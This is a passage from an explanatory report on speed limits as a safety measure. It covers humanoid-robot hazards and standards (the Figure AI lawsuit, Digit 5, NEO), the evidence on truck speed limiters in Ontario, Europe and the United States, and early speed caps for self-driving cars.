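A humanoid can also injure someone while standing steady, because arms strong enough to lift crates can break bones. This danger is central to a lawsuit against Figure AI, a Californian company that wants to put humanoids in factories and homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued in federal court in California on 21 November 2025, as Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports. He says the company fired him for warning that its robots were dangerous.

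Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* quotes much of the complaint, in which Gruendel alleges that Figure had no formal safety procedures, incident-reporting system or process for assessing the robots' risks when he arrived. In July 2025 he tested how hard the Figure 02 model could hit. He says it moved at superhuman speed and struck with twenty times the force at which pain begins. He calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. If his pain threshold was the 280 newtons that ISO permits for a brief blow to the chest or hand, the robot hit with about 5,600 newtons.

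He also describes a malfunction in which a robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee standing beside it. The blow left a gash a quarter of an inch (6 millimetres) deep in the stainless-steel door. Gruendel says that he then pushed for an emergency stop button, and that the company cooperated at first but more or less abandoned the project. He also alleges that someone removed a safety feature because they disliked how it looked.

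According to DDG's *Safety of Humanoid Robots and Whistleblower Protections* (2025), a law firm's note on the case, Figure dismissed him on 2 September 2025, citing a change in direction. That was a few days after his most detailed written warnings. One of the California laws he relies on presumes retaliation when an employer dismisses someone within 90 days of a protected complaint, although the employer can rebut this. He wants lost wages, damages and penalties.

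Figure denies all this. A spokesperson told CNBC that the company had dismissed Gruendel for poor performance and would discredit his "falsehoods" in court. News outlets do not appear to have reported a ruling or a settlement, so no court has yet tested his measurements or his account of the refrigerator. Even a trial might not settle how hard the robot hits, because the case is about employment and a jury could find that Figure retaliated against him without deciding that question.

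The force he alleges is at least plausible for a machine built to do a person's work. Such a robot needs quick, strong joints to move heavy things at a useful pace and to catch its balance, though it can pick up a part with less force. Futurism notes that Figure 02 robots had just finished 11 months at a BMW plant in the United States, where the company says they contributed to more than 30,000 cars. An arm that met ISO's contact limits at all times would probably have had to work more slowly.

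### Slower near people: China's standards

China's first six national standards for humanoid robots take effect on 1 April 2027. They recommend that a robot move no faster than 0.5 metres per second near people, about half an adult's strolling pace. 北京日报's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), a Beijing newspaper's interview with one of the lead drafters, calls this limit a safety red line. But it is only a recommendation, which presumably leaves manufacturers some freedom to exceed it.

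The same standards require a robot to be capable of at least 1 metre per second on flat ground without a load. At that speed, it has four times the kinetic energy it would have at the recommended limit. The requirement doesn't conflict with that limit, which applies only near people. The standards also recommend that the robot be able to move objects of 15 kilograms or more. E Lei, who is in charge of standards at the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, describes such capability figures as minimums.

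Manufacturers can build robots that move much faster than the recommended half a metre per second. Tiangong Ultra, a robot from E Lei's centre, won a 100-metre race in 2026 in 8.64 seconds, averaging 11.6 metres per second. At that speed, it has more than 500 times the kinetic energy it would have at the recommended speed. Only software can hold such a robot to the recommended speed. E Lei says the priority now is steady work, not records, but this choice about how to use the robot doesn't make its motors any weaker.

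If a robot spends half its time walking, halving its speed all the time would reduce its output by a third. If it slows only when people are nearby, and they are nearby a tenth of the time, the loss is about 3%. The interview gives the example of a robot taking a glass of water to someone sitting two metres away. At 0.5 metres per second, the walk takes four seconds instead of two, and nobody is likely to mind the delay. A robot carrying laundry through a busy hospital would lose much more output, because it would hardly ever be far enough from people to speed up.

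A humanoid robot moving at half a metre per second could still hurt someone it bumped into. ISO's contact formula, which engineers developed for robot arms, gives a force of about 400 newtons if a rigid 70-kilogram robot walks into someone's chest at that speed, counting its full weight. ISO permits 280 newtons for a brief blow, and the robot would have to weigh about 18 kilograms or less to stay within that limit. Since ISO's limits mark roughly where pain begins, such a bump would probably hurt a healthy adult without injuring them, unless it knocked them over.

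The recommendation gives much less protection against falls. Digit 5 walking at 0.5 metres per second would have 16 joules of kinetic energy, about one seventieth of what it would release by toppling. Even a robot standing still can fall on someone. A limit on walking speed also would not have stopped the punch Gruendel describes, because a robot can swing its arm at full speed without taking a step.

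Other requirements deal with balance more directly. The robot must update its information about its joints and posture at least 200 times a second, and it must calculate a whole-body movement within 20 milliseconds. Faster corrections should mean fewer falls, but the update requirement probably won't make good robots any steadier. E Lei says that a humanoid updating less often than 200 times a second can barely move, or moves too awkwardly to work. The requirement therefore excludes robots that would hardly be usable.

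The standards also set minimum scores for competence: 90% success in picking up rigid objects with one arm, 85% for soft or fragile ones, and 95% accuracy in extracting and combining information. These scores are reasonable for useful work but low for safety, because a robot that detected 95% of the people who came near it would fail to slow down for one in 20.

### Stopping or sitting down: Digit 5

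Agility has made Digit stronger and added ways for it to react to people. Digit 5 can repeatedly lift 50 pounds (22.7 kilograms), up from about 35. It detects people with cameras, other sensors and AI that runs on an onboard Nvidia computer, and can then move out of the way, stop or sit down. Agility's technology chief, Pras Velagapudi, says in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) that the response depends on what kind of human presence the robot detects. A promotional video shows the robot dropping to its knees when someone comes round a corner.

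Sitting down makes sense for a biped because it lowers the centre of mass, so the robot has less far to fall. A stable sitting posture would also let it lose power without toppling. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Agility's chief executive describes another option, switching off parts of the robot when someone is near. For example, the arms could go limp while the legs keep balancing, which would stop the robot from hitting someone with its arms, though it could still fall.

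Agility Robotics calls the result cooperative safety, which it defines as working in the same space as people without barriers but at a safe distance. Digit 5 could share an aisle with a warehouse worker, but a robot that backs away or sits down when someone approaches cannot help a patient out of bed and would be poorly suited to helping someone carry a table. Brooks argues that humanoids will have to do work like helping patients out of bed, where people lean on the robots and the robots touch people.

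Where people only pass by, the amount of lost output depends on how often they pass. If the robot takes 15 seconds to sit, wait and stand up again, one encounter every 10 minutes would reduce output by 2.5%, and one every minute by 25%. A robot that sits down in a narrow aisle may also block it.

A humanoid needs more room to stop in time than a robot arm does. Suppose Digit 5 is walking at 1 metre per second and needs a tenth of a second to react and one second to come to a steady stand. Someone approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers nearly 1.8 metres in that time, and the robot covers another 0.6. It would have to detect the person from 2.4 metres away to avoid touching them, and from more than 4 metres to leave room for a fall as well. Corners and tall shelves in warehouses often hide people until they are closer than that.

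In October 2026 Agility added protection from outside the robot through a partnership with FORT Robotics. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot at once, and systems that extend the robot's awareness beyond its own sensors, so that sensors around the building could warn Digit about someone behind a corner. But this makes safety depend partly on communication again, and that dependence made earlier Digits fall. The newer design should handle a lost connection better because it responds with a controlled stop.

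If detection fails, Digit 5 is more dangerous than its predecessor, which weighed about 65 kilograms. Digit 5 is twice as heavy, so it releases about twice as much energy when it topples. The extra weight probably helps it carry more and run for longer, but the load it can lift has risen by only about 40%. A dropped crate is also a hazard, even if the robot keeps its balance and has detected everyone in the room. A 22.7-kilogram crate falling from the robot's maximum working height of 2.2 metres would land with about 490 joules of energy.

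Agility's record doesn't settle whether the new system works. Its robots have logged more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, according to Claims Journal. That is about 2% of the three million failure-free hours needed to confirm a rate below one dangerous failure per million hours. The robots also spent those hours behind barriers, so the record shows how reliably they move bins but not how well they detect people.

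The company also has a financial interest in the answer. In 2025 it had about $1.8 million in revenue and an operating loss of $140 million, and it is going public in a deal that values it at $2.5 billion. Its orders are worth about $300 million, but 智东西 points out that they depend on the robot meeting its specifications and delivery dates. Before the robot's release, the chief executive told McKinsey that the company had solved the problem of cooperative safety. Customers have good reason to wait for results from working sites before they accept that claim.

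### Light bodies and soft joints: robots for the home

Homes leave little room for people to keep their distance from a robot, so some manufacturers have made the robot itself less dangerous. The best-known example is NEO, a home humanoid from 1X. When 1X started taking orders in October 2025, it said NEO was about 1.68 metres tall and weighed 30 kilograms, less than a quarter of Digit 5's weight. It said NEO could carry 25 kilograms, slightly more than Digit 5 can lift.

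The table compares the two with the previous Digit. It assumes that each robot carries nothing and has its centre of mass halfway up.

| Robot | Weight | Energy walking at 0.5 m/s | Energy walking at 1 m/s | Energy released by toppling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEO | 30 kg | 4 J | 15 J | 250 J |
| Previous Digit | 65 kg | 8 J | 33 J | 560 J |
| Digit 5 | 129 kg | 16 J | 65 J | 1,150 J |

Low weight reduces the harm from a fall as well as from a bump. Once the robot is falling, neither a speed limit nor a person detector can do that. But 250 joules is about the energy of a 25-kilogram sack falling one metre, which could badly hurt a small child playing on the floor, and a robot that falls down a staircase would fall further.

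NEO also uses motors that pull on tendons to move its limbs, which 1X presents as the reason its movements are gentle. Many robot joints use a small, fast motor with high gearing. Pushing such an arm backwards means spinning the motor through the gears, which multiply the motor's inertia by the square of the gear ratio. A ratio of 100 to 1 multiplies it by 10,000, while a ratio of 10 to 1 multiplies it by only 100. An arm with low gearing therefore gives way more easily in a collision, as if it were lighter. Because this effect comes from the hardware, it helps even in the first few milliseconds of an impact, before any software could react.

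Soft joints make it harder to hold a tool steady or press a part firmly into place, because the arm gives way. Brooks also points out that the learning methods behind today's walking robots depend on a very stiff structure, so a softer robot may be harder to balance. If it falls more often, it loses part of the benefit of being light.

A light robot can still be strong and fast. 1X also said that NEO could lift 70 kilograms, which takes nearly 700 newtons, about five times the sustained force that ISO permits against a worker's chest. Lifting uses both arms and the legs, so a single hand may manage far less, but the robot could probably still squeeze someone hard enough to hurt them unless its software limited its force. The specification for an earlier version listed a walking speed of 4 kilometres per hour and a running speed of 12. At the higher speed, a 30-kilogram robot has about 167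 joules of kinetic energy, ten times as much as Digit 5 at China's recommended limit.

Supporting a person is the household job a light robot is least able to do. An 80-kilogram man who leans on a 30-kilogram robot as he gets out of a chair may pull it over on top of himself. A heavier machine with a wide base would be better for this, which is a problem for companies that hope to sell humanoids as carers for old people. Making the robot smaller as well as lighter limits it further. Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, lists its G1 humanoid at about 1.3 metres and 35 kilograms, with an arm that can carry about 2 kilograms. It can lift a plate or a book, but it cannot lift a full laundry basket or reach a high shelf.

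Low weight also does not prevent accidents that take very little force, such as spilling boiling water or bringing a knife to a toddler. A home has many more opportunities for such accidents than a warehouse that handles plastic bins.

Agility argues that companies should sell to factories first, where trained staff follow rules, and build up the technology and evidence they will need for shops, hospitals and, last of all, homes. It says robots that bump into people in public demonstrations come from companies that have not made safety a priority. This view serves Agility's commercial interests, since it is a competitor and makes a heavy robot unsuited to living rooms. But rules are less reliable protection in a home, because a two-year-old cannot be counted on to stay out of a robot's way as a factory worker can.

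### A standard still in draft

No international safety standard for balancing robots has been finished yet. Agility Robotics proposed one, ISO 25785-1, which a working group of the ISO robotics committee is writing. According to Automation World, the proposal used "dynamically stable industrial mobile manipulators" because "humanoid" is vague. The term covers any industrial robot with arms that moves around and has to keep balancing, whatever it looks like. In mid-2026, Agility described both the standard and an American technical report on the same kind of robot as still in development.

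The drafters have to decide what counts as a safe state for a machine that falls when it loses power. Existing rules for robot arms can end with removing the power, but doing that to a biped may create the danger. The drafters could, for example, require a robot to sit before it switches off, or require enough distance for it to fall without hitting anyone. Requiring distance would protect people even when the balancing software fails, but it would use up much of the space that companies want to save by removing the barriers.

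Until the standard exists, a manufacturer can sell a humanoid for use near people but has to make its own case that the robot is safe. The EU's Machinery Regulation sets general duties on hazards but includes no test for a falling robot. Agility says it is contributing to the standard and leading some of the projects. Its engineers probably know more than almost anyone about how these machines fail, but their own product will have to pass the test they are helping to write.

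Even when finished, ISO 25785-1 would not cover a home robot like NEO, which operates around children and visitors who have had no training, because the standard is for industrial robots. Voluntary standards have traditionally treated machines for the home as a separate category, service robots, but humanoids don't fit clearly into either category.

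## Speed limiters on heavy trucks: adopted in Ontario, abandoned in the United States

Humanoid robots are too new for anyone to know how many injuries a speed limit on them would prevent, but heavy trucks have a much longer record. A truck's speed limiter is a setting in the engine's computer that cuts the fuel supply at a chosen speed. It is the best-measured case of a speed limit built into a machine, because researchers have compared crashes with and without it. All of these studies involved human drivers. The physics of a crash is the same when software drives, but an AI driver might not tamper with the limiter, hurry to make up lost time or lose pay for covering fewer miles, as human drivers do.

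Speed limits for heavy road vehicles are older than the petrol engine. Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 restricted steam-powered road vehicles to 4 miles per hour in the country and 2 in towns, and required someone to walk ahead with a red flag. In 1896 Parliament exempted vehicles under three tons and allowed them up to 14 mph, which officials then lowered to 12. Historians have often blamed the Act for Britain starting to make cars later than France and Germany. Others think it mattered less, because railways already carried most long-distance traffic and practical petrol cars did not appear until the mid-1880s. The loss is hard to measure because much of it would have been vehicles that nobody built.

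### How crash risk rises with speed

A modern limiter usually lowers a truck's speed by only a few kilometres per hour, so its value depends on how much such a small reduction improves safety. Researchers often estimate this with the power model, developed by the Swedish road-safety researcher Göran Nilsson. If the average speed on a road changes from v₀ to v₁, the model multiplies the number of fatal crashes by (v₁/v₀)⁴ and the number of crashes with any injury by (v₁/v₀)². A fall from 110 to 105 km/h, less than 5%, would therefore mean 17% fewer fatal crashes and 9% fewer injury crashes. Fatal crashes fall by more than kinetic energy does because a lower speed makes injury crashes less common and each one less likely to kill.

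The exponents are averages, and later work found smaller ones for town streets than for fast roads, but the general relationship has broad support. Plonka, Byrne and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluation of Ontario's Speed Limiter Program for Large Trucks*, cite an analysis of 97 studies in which speed was the main determinant of crash frequency. They also cite a study in which the risk of a fatal or injury crash doubled with every 5 km/h above 60. The power model would give an increase of only 17% for the first 5 km/h, but the two are not directly comparable because the study used the speeds of individual vehicles and the model uses the average for a whole road. Part of the extra risk may come from driving faster than everyone else.

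A large truck can weigh 20 to 30 times as much as a car, so when the two collide, the car's speed changes far more than the truck's. About one in five traffic deaths in Ontario results from a collision involving a large truck, although the truck's driver is less often at fault than the other driver.

### What Ontario measured

On 1 January 2009, Ontario began requiring speed limiters set at 105 km/h or less on trucks built after 1994 that had electronic engine controls and a rated weight above 11,793 kilograms. Quebec introduced the same limit that day. The speed limit on Ontario's fastest roads was 100 km/h, so the rule left truck drivers a margin of up to 5 km/h.

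Plonka and colleagues, who worked for the province's transport ministry, compared collisions from 2006 to 2008 with collisions from 2010 to 2012. They left out 2009 because officials spent its first six months educating drivers instead of charging them. To separate the limiter's effect from changes in traffic, they calculated what share of the drivers whom police considered at fault were at fault for speeding. If trucks merely drove fewer kilometres, every kind of fault should become rarer and the share should stay about the same. Drivers of all other vehicles, mostly cars, were the comparison group.

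| Drivers at fault for speeding, out of all drivers at fault | 2006–2008 | 2010–2012 | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large trucks, 100 km/h roads | 46 of 4,320 (1.1%) | 11 of 3,817 (0.3%) | −73% |
| Other vehicles, 100 km/h roads | 1,544 of 41,928 (3.7%) | 1,117 of 43,694 (2.6%) | −30% |
| Large trucks, 80 km/h roads | 29 of 2,118 (1.4%) | 9 of 1,599 (0.6%) | −59% |
| Other vehicles, 80 km/h roads | 1,564 of 57,273 (2.7%) | 1,137 of 47,949 (2.4%) | −13% |

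On the 100 km/h roads, the share fell by 73% for truck drivers and by 30% for others, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.005). The absolute change was small. Police blamed 35 fewer truck drivers for speeding in collisions over three years, or about 12 a year in a province of 13 million people. The number of truck drivers in collisions of any kind on these roads fell from 9,485 to 8,427, while the number of other drivers rose. The recession that began in 2008 may explain part of that fall, since less freight means fewer trucks on the road.

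Plonka and colleagues checked whether truck drivers sped on 80 km/h roads to make up for lost time, and found no sign of it. But the share at fault for speeding on these roads fell by 59%, even though a truck there can exceed the speed limit by 25 km/h before the limiter acts. This suggests that something else contributed to the fall, such as stricter enforcement or more careful trucking companies. Police may also have become less inclined to blame speed once they knew that trucks had limiters. Comparing trucks with cars cannot rule out any of these explanations, because none of them would have affected cars. Buses and smaller trucks, which were not required to have limiters, would have been a better comparison group, but they had too few collisions.

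The study also can't show whether the rule saved lives, because crash counts were so low that the team had to group fatal crashes with those that caused injuries or vehicle damage.

*Speed Limiters*, by Hickman and colleagues (2012), covers many more crashes, more than 15,000 among about 138,000 trucks in 20 American fleets. Trucks without limiters had 1.94 times the rate of crashes that a limiter might have affected. But the American companies chose whether to use limiters, whereas Ontario's rule applied to careful and careless companies alike. Companies that chose limiters may also have hired and trained their drivers more carefully, which could explain some of the difference in crash rates.

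### Drivers who changed the setting

From August 2014 to August 2015, Ontario officers stopped 496 trucks from Ontario and Quebec for speeding and tried to read the limiter setting from each engine's computer. In 239 (48%), the computer showed a setting of 105 km/h although the truck had been going faster. Another 23% showed a higher setting, 28% gave no reading, and 1% of the drivers refused the check. One way to cheat is to enter a false tyre size or gear ratio, so that the computer miscalculates the truck's speed.

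Plonka and colleagues treat all 239 cases as deliberate tampering. That may be slightly unfair, because a limiter cuts fuel but doesn't brake, so a truck can exceed its setting downhill. The law allows for this by presuming that a limiter is off only at 115 km/h or above. But more than half of the 239 drivers were driving at 110 to 114 km/h, which suggests that many knew the threshold.

Officers had already caught these drivers speeding, so their cases do not show how common tampering is. In a separate survey of 1,139 trucks, about 80% were travelling at or below 105 km/h, and 105 was the most common speed. Of 47 large buses, which were not required to have limiters, 92% were travelling faster than 105. The sample of buses is small, but the contrast is good evidence that limiters slowed most trucks despite tampering.

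Transport Canada's *Assessment of a Heavy Truck Speed Limiter Requirement in Canada* reports that Australian officials put the rate of tampering with speed limiters at 10% to 30%, and that data from Sweden suggested 40% of heavy trucks were exceeding their maximum speed. Replacing the driver with software would remove one person with a motive to tamper, but the truck's owner would still have one.

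### Do slower trucks cause crashes?

The best-known opponent of limiters is the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents American truckers who own their vehicles. Its *Speed Limiters will Negatively Impact Safety* (2018) argues that a mandate would make roads more dangerous by increasing interactions between trucks and cars.

The arithmetic supports the claim about interactions. If 1,000 cars an hour travel along a road at 75 mph, there are about 13 cars on each mile. In an hour, 67 cars will pass a truck doing 70 mph, and 133 will pass one doing 65. Trucks with nearly the same top speed also take a long time to pass each other. A truck limited to 105 km/h that has to gain 80 metres on one doing 103 blocks the next lane for nearly two and a half minutes, or about 4 kilometres. Britain responded to this problem by keeping heavy vehicles to the inside lane of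 motorways.

More passing does not necessarily mean more deaths, because a limiter may prevent some severe crashes while causing some milder ones. A truck doing 75 mph that fails to brake for stopped traffic hits it at 75 mph, while a car doing 75 that runs into the back of a truck doing 65 hits it at a relative speed of 10 mph. However, a car that slides under a trailer loses much of the protection its front end would normally give.

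Before Ontario's rule took effect, Transport Canada tested the trade-off in a traffic simulation. The simulated motorways carried 500 or 2,000 vehicles per lane each hour, and the limiters were set at speeds from 80 to 110 km/h. An index used vehicles' speed differences, spacing and braking ability to estimate how likely they were to collide. In light traffic, limiters set at 105 km/h improved safety, with the largest gain at 90 and a smaller effect at 110. At 2,000 vehicles per lane each hour, close to the road's capacity, mandatory limiters could make the road less safe than no mandate, especially near ramps, where vehicles merge and change lanes. In a simulation of a real motorway near Toronto, limiters set at 105 km/h improved safety in 21 of 30 runs.

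The simulation probably exaggerates both the benefit and the harm. In it, only 35% of trucks have limiters set at 105 km/h without a mandate. Transport Canada estimated that 77% of heavy trucks in North America already used limiters, at an average setting of 105 km/h, so a mandate would change less than it does in the simulation. On two-lane rural roads, where cars must enter the oncoming lane to overtake, slowing trucks could also lead more drivers to overtake unsafely. About 40% of truck drivers exceeded 105 km/h on several such roads in Alberta and Saskatchewan, and Transport Canada said the overtaking risk needed further study.

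Ontario's collision records allow a more direct test of whether slower trucks are hit from behind more often. If they were, then among trucks involved in collisions, the share hit from behind by another vehicle should have risen noticeably after 2009. It rose only from 10.0% to 10.5%, while the share for other vehicles rose from 18.6% to 21.3%. The number of trucks hit from behind fell from 951 to 882. These figures are reassuring about a limiter set slightly above the legal limit for all traffic, but they are weaker evidence about a 65 mph limiter on a road where cars may legally drive at 80 mph.

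Canadian courts considered the same objection. Police charged an Ontario trucker, Gene Michaud, in 2009 for having his limiter set at 109.4 km/h. With OOIDA's support, he argued that the law endangered him by making him drive slower than the traffic around him. A justice of the peace acquitted him in 2012, but a higher court reversed the decision a year later after admitting new evidence, including the American fleet study. In 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear a further appeal.

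The strongest recent support for OOIDA's argument comes from the American Midwest. Srivastava, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Implications of Truck Regulations*, studied crashes in ten states. Indiana, Michigan and some counties in Illinois set lower speed limits for trucks than for cars. In these three states, other vehicles ran into the back of trucks substantially more often than elsewhere, as OOIDA's argument predicts. Slower trucks should also have run into other vehicles less often, but the rate of those crashes was not significantly different.

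Srivastava and colleagues still call their overall results inconclusive. The three states differ from the others in more than their speed limits, and heavy traffic around Chicago raises the figures for Illinois. Kentucky and Ohio, which have the same limits for cars and trucks, also had high death rates. An earlier federal study of nine states, three of which had changed their policy during the 1990s, found no consistent effect. A gap of a few kilometres per hour therefore seems to do little harm, but nobody has established whether a gap of 10 mph is harmful.

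### Europe's 90 km/h rule

European trucks have long driven much more slowly than the cars around them. The European Communities' *Council Directive 92/6/EEC* (1992) introduced speed limiters for trucks above 12 tonnes, and a later directive extended them to all goods vehicles above 3.5 tonnes. The maximum is 90 km/h, while many European motorways allow cars 120 or 130.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) gives the reasoning behind the rule. An engine strong enough to pull a loaded truck uphill can also drive it on the flat faster than its brakes and tyres are designed for. A smaller engine would prevent this, but the truck would climb hills very slowly. A limiter caps the speed without reducing the power available for climbing, but it is easier to alter than an engine.

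Evidence for the European rule is limited, given how long it has been in force. Transport & Mobility Leuven's *Speed Limitation Devices*, an evaluation for the Commission, modelled speeds before and after the rule because the measured data were too poor to use. It estimated that limiters reduce fatal motorway accidents involving heavy goods vehicles by 9% and serious ones by 4%. Accidents involving heavy trucks in Britain fell by 26% after 1992, according to Transport Canada, but no study has separated the effect of limiters from that of other changes on British roads.

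Lowering the setting further would reduce fatal accidents by less than the power model predicts. *Evaluation study on speed limitation devices* estimates that an 80 km/h limit for heavy trucks would cut fatal accidents involving them by about 5%. The power model gives a 38% reduction if every truck slows from 90 to 80 km/h everywhere. The estimate is lower because a limiter slows trucks only on motorways and fast rural roads, and would not stop one from doing 80 on a street with a limit of 50.

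The same evaluation estimates a reduction of about 25% for intelligent speed assistance, which adapts to the local speed limit. If it identifies that limit correctly, it can be safer than a fixed limiter because it also works on streets with low limits, unlike most conditional limits on robot arms, which are less safe than fixed ones. A fixed limiter set low enough to protect pedestrians in towns would make trucks too slow to use on motorways.

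In December 2025 the Commission proposed to exempt electric vans weighing between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes from the speed-limiter rule. The weight of the battery can push an electric van over the 3.5-tonne threshold, so it needs a limiter when a diesel van carrying the same load does not, and the Commission says the cost puts buyers off. The exemption looks backwards on energy grounds, because a 4.25-tonne van carries 21% more kinetic energy than a 3.5-tonne van at the same speed. The Commission answers that modern vans have driver assistance, including intelligent speed assistance, that did not exist when the rule was extended to vans in 2002.

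### The American proposal

In 2006 the American Trucking Associations, which represents trucking companies, asked the federal government to limit new trucks to 68 mph. Many large fleets already used limiters, so a mandate would mostly have slowed their competitors. Ten years later NHTSA, which regulates vehicle manufacturers, and the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, responded with a proposal. Their *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Speed Limiting Devices* (2016) would have required limiters on new trucks and buses above 26,000 pounds, the same threshold as in Ontario.

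The agencies analysed three possible limiter speeds without choosing one. The table also shows how each would affect a truck that would otherwise drive steadily at 70 mph.

| Maximum speed | Estimated lives saved per year | Reduction in kinetic energy from 70 mph | Extra time over 500 miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 mph | 162–498 | 27% | 71 minutes |
| 65 mph | 63–214 | 14% | 33 minutes |
| 68 mph | 27–96 | 6% | 13 minutes |

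These estimates count only the benefit of making crashes less severe. The agencies started with an average of 1,044 deaths a year in crashes on fast roads where the heavy vehicle's speed had probably made the outcome worse. They estimated that a 65 mph limit would have saved between 6% and 20% of these people. They could not estimate how many crashes the limiters would prevent or might cause. They also had less confidence in their figures for 60 mph than in those for the other two speeds.

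The estimated annual cost ranged from $209 million to $1.561 billion across the three speeds. At 65 mph, the agencies valued the lives saved at $716 million to $2.4 billion a year and the savings in fuel and emissions at another $848 million. The lowest total benefit at 65 mph, $1.564 billion, slightly exceeds the highest cost estimate for any of the speeds.

But more than half of that lowest total comes from fuel and emissions, and fuel savings are a doubtful reason for a mandate. Trucking companies pay for their own fuel, so those that would gain by slowing down can already do it. Transport Canada concluded that the extra fuel a truck burns above 105 km/h costs more than the time saved is worth, but Srivastava and colleagues report that most studies found longer journeys cancelled out the savings in fuel and wear. *The Costs and Gains of Raising Truck Speed Limits* (Zhang and Musabbir,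 2024) simulated higher limits in California. Travel-time costs fell by up to 26%, fuel costs rose by up to 29%, and the cost of additional crashes often cancelled out the time savings. The balance depends heavily on wages, so a truck without a paid driver would lose less by going slowly.

### The price of an hour and the price of a life

Regulators weigh deaths against hours of driving by converting both into money. They usually price an hour at the wage and a death at the value of a statistical life, which they infer from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. The American proposal works out to about $11 million for each life saved, including some of the other economic costs of crashes.

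Such figures can be compared with the choices governments make about speed limits. In 1987 Congress allowed states to raise the limit on rural interstate highways from 55 to 65 mph, and 40 states did so. *Using Mandated Speed Limits to Measure the Value of a Statistical Life*, by the economists Orley Ashenfelter and Michael Greenstone, estimates that speeds rose by 2.5 mph, or 4%, while death rates rose by roughly 35%. Drivers saved about 125,000 hours for each additional death. At the average wage, those hours were worth $1.54 million in 1997 dollars. If the states that raised their limits thought the time saved was worth more than the lives lost, they valued a life at no more than that amount.

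*Estimating the Value of a Statistical Life* (Ashenfelter and Greenstone, 2004) based these figures only on the changes in speed that came from the new limit. A simple comparison of fast and slow roads showed almost no relationship between speed and deaths, because people slow down when the weather or the road is dangerous. The study compared the 21 states that raised the limit and had usable data with seven states that kept 55 mph, and with roads where the limit had not changed.

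The estimate is still rough, with a sampling error that Ashenfelter and Greenstone put at around a third of the value. Estimates for single states run from minus $1.12 million in Arkansas to $9.71 million in Wisconsin, and only three of the 21 were statistically significant. The 35% rise in deaths is also about twice what the power model predicts for a 4% rise in speed. The fastest drivers may have sped up by more than the average, or the estimate may be too high.

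A deeper problem is the assumption that legislators understood the trade-off and chose as their voters would have wanted. A driver notices saving ten minutes on a trip but cannot notice a slightly higher chance of being killed. Measured in time alone, the higher limit seems to lose more than it saves. The 125,000 hours saved per death add up to about 14 years, counting nights, and a person who dies at 40 may lose another 40 years.

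The case for a truck speed limiter depends heavily on the dollar value placed on a life. Ashenfelter and Greenstone's figure, adjusted for inflation to 2013, is about $2.2 million, a fifth of what the agencies used. At that value, the lives saved by a 65 mph limit would be worth roughly $140 million to $480 million a year, instead of $716 million to $2.4 billion. Without the fuel savings, the mandate's costs might then exceed its benefits.

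### Why the agencies withdrew it

FMCSA tried to revive the proposal in 2022, this time for existing trucks whose engine computers could already limit their speed. More than 15,000 of the 15,638 comments it received opposed the plan, and about 300 supported it. Both agencies withdrew the proposal on 24 July 2025. FMCSA and NHTSA's *Parts and Accessories Necessary for Safe Operation; Speed Limiting Devices; Withdrawal* (2025) concludes that the 2016 proposal lacked "a sufficiently clear and compelling safety justification". The agencies did not find that limiters are dangerous or lower their estimate of 63 to 214 lives saved a year.

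The agencies' main complaint was that they still did not know whether limiters would increase or reduce total crashes, since cars might run into the back of slower trucks. They set aside evidence from abroad because drivers, traffic and trucks differ between countries. That is a fair reason to discount European results but a weak reason to discount Ontario's, because many of the same trucks drive on both sides of the border. The agencies could also have commissioned their own study in the almost nine years since the proposal.

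They also argued that automatic emergency braking would prevent some of the same crashes, perhaps at a lower cost. This makes the old estimate of lives saved too high, but speed still matters. If a truck doing 65 mph brakes just in time to stop behind a queue, a truck doing 75 mph that brakes equally hard from the same point hits the queue at 37 mph. Emergency braking also fails if its sensor misses the queue, so speed limiters and automatic braking work better together. The American Trucking Associations suggested combining them, with a higher limit of 70 mph for trucks that have automatic braking.

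The objections about lost output are more persuasive. American law allows a truck driver to drive for at most 11 hours before a long rest. In that time, a driver could cover 825 miles at a steady 75 mph but only 715 at 65 mph, so moving the same freight would take 15% more driving days. The real loss would be smaller, because few drivers hold their top speed all day. The agencies had not considered that slower driving could put more trucks on the road, with more fuel burned and more chances to crash. They also could not estimate the delays to cars stuck behind trucks or the cost of late deliveries of farm produce. Many drivers are paid by the mile, and the agencies expected that small owner-operators might lose profits.

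Other reasons were legal and political. More than half of the states allow trucks to exceed 68 mph on some roads, so a federal limiter would have overridden their decisions. Opponents also argued that a limiter requirement would amount to a national speed limit, which Congress had repealed in 1995. A presidential order of February 2025 directed agencies to rescind rules that go beyond the best reading of the law, and the limiter rule was still only a proposal.

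The agencies pointed out that recently built heavy trucks already have speed limiters and that owners remain free to use them. Many do, but while owners keep the fuel savings, much of the safety benefit goes to people in other vehicles, so owners who consider only their own costs will tend to choose a higher speed than a regulator who considers everyone's.

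## Self-driving cars approved only up to a set speed

Regulators have often approved self-driving cars only at low speed at first, then raised the limit later. In principle, this lets the manufacturer build up a safety record while its crashes are still mild, but regulators have sometimes raised the limit before there was much of a record to examine.

Engineers sort automated cars into levels. A Level 2 car steers and brakes, but the driver must keep watching the road. In a Level 3 car, the driver may look away but must take over when the car signals. A Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, needs no driver within its approved area.

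### From 60 to 130 km/h in two years

UN Regulation 157, adopted in June 2020, was the first binding international rule for Level 3 cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without supervision. The original text, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), limited these systems to 60 km/h "in a first step". It also restricted them to roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate the two directions of traffic.

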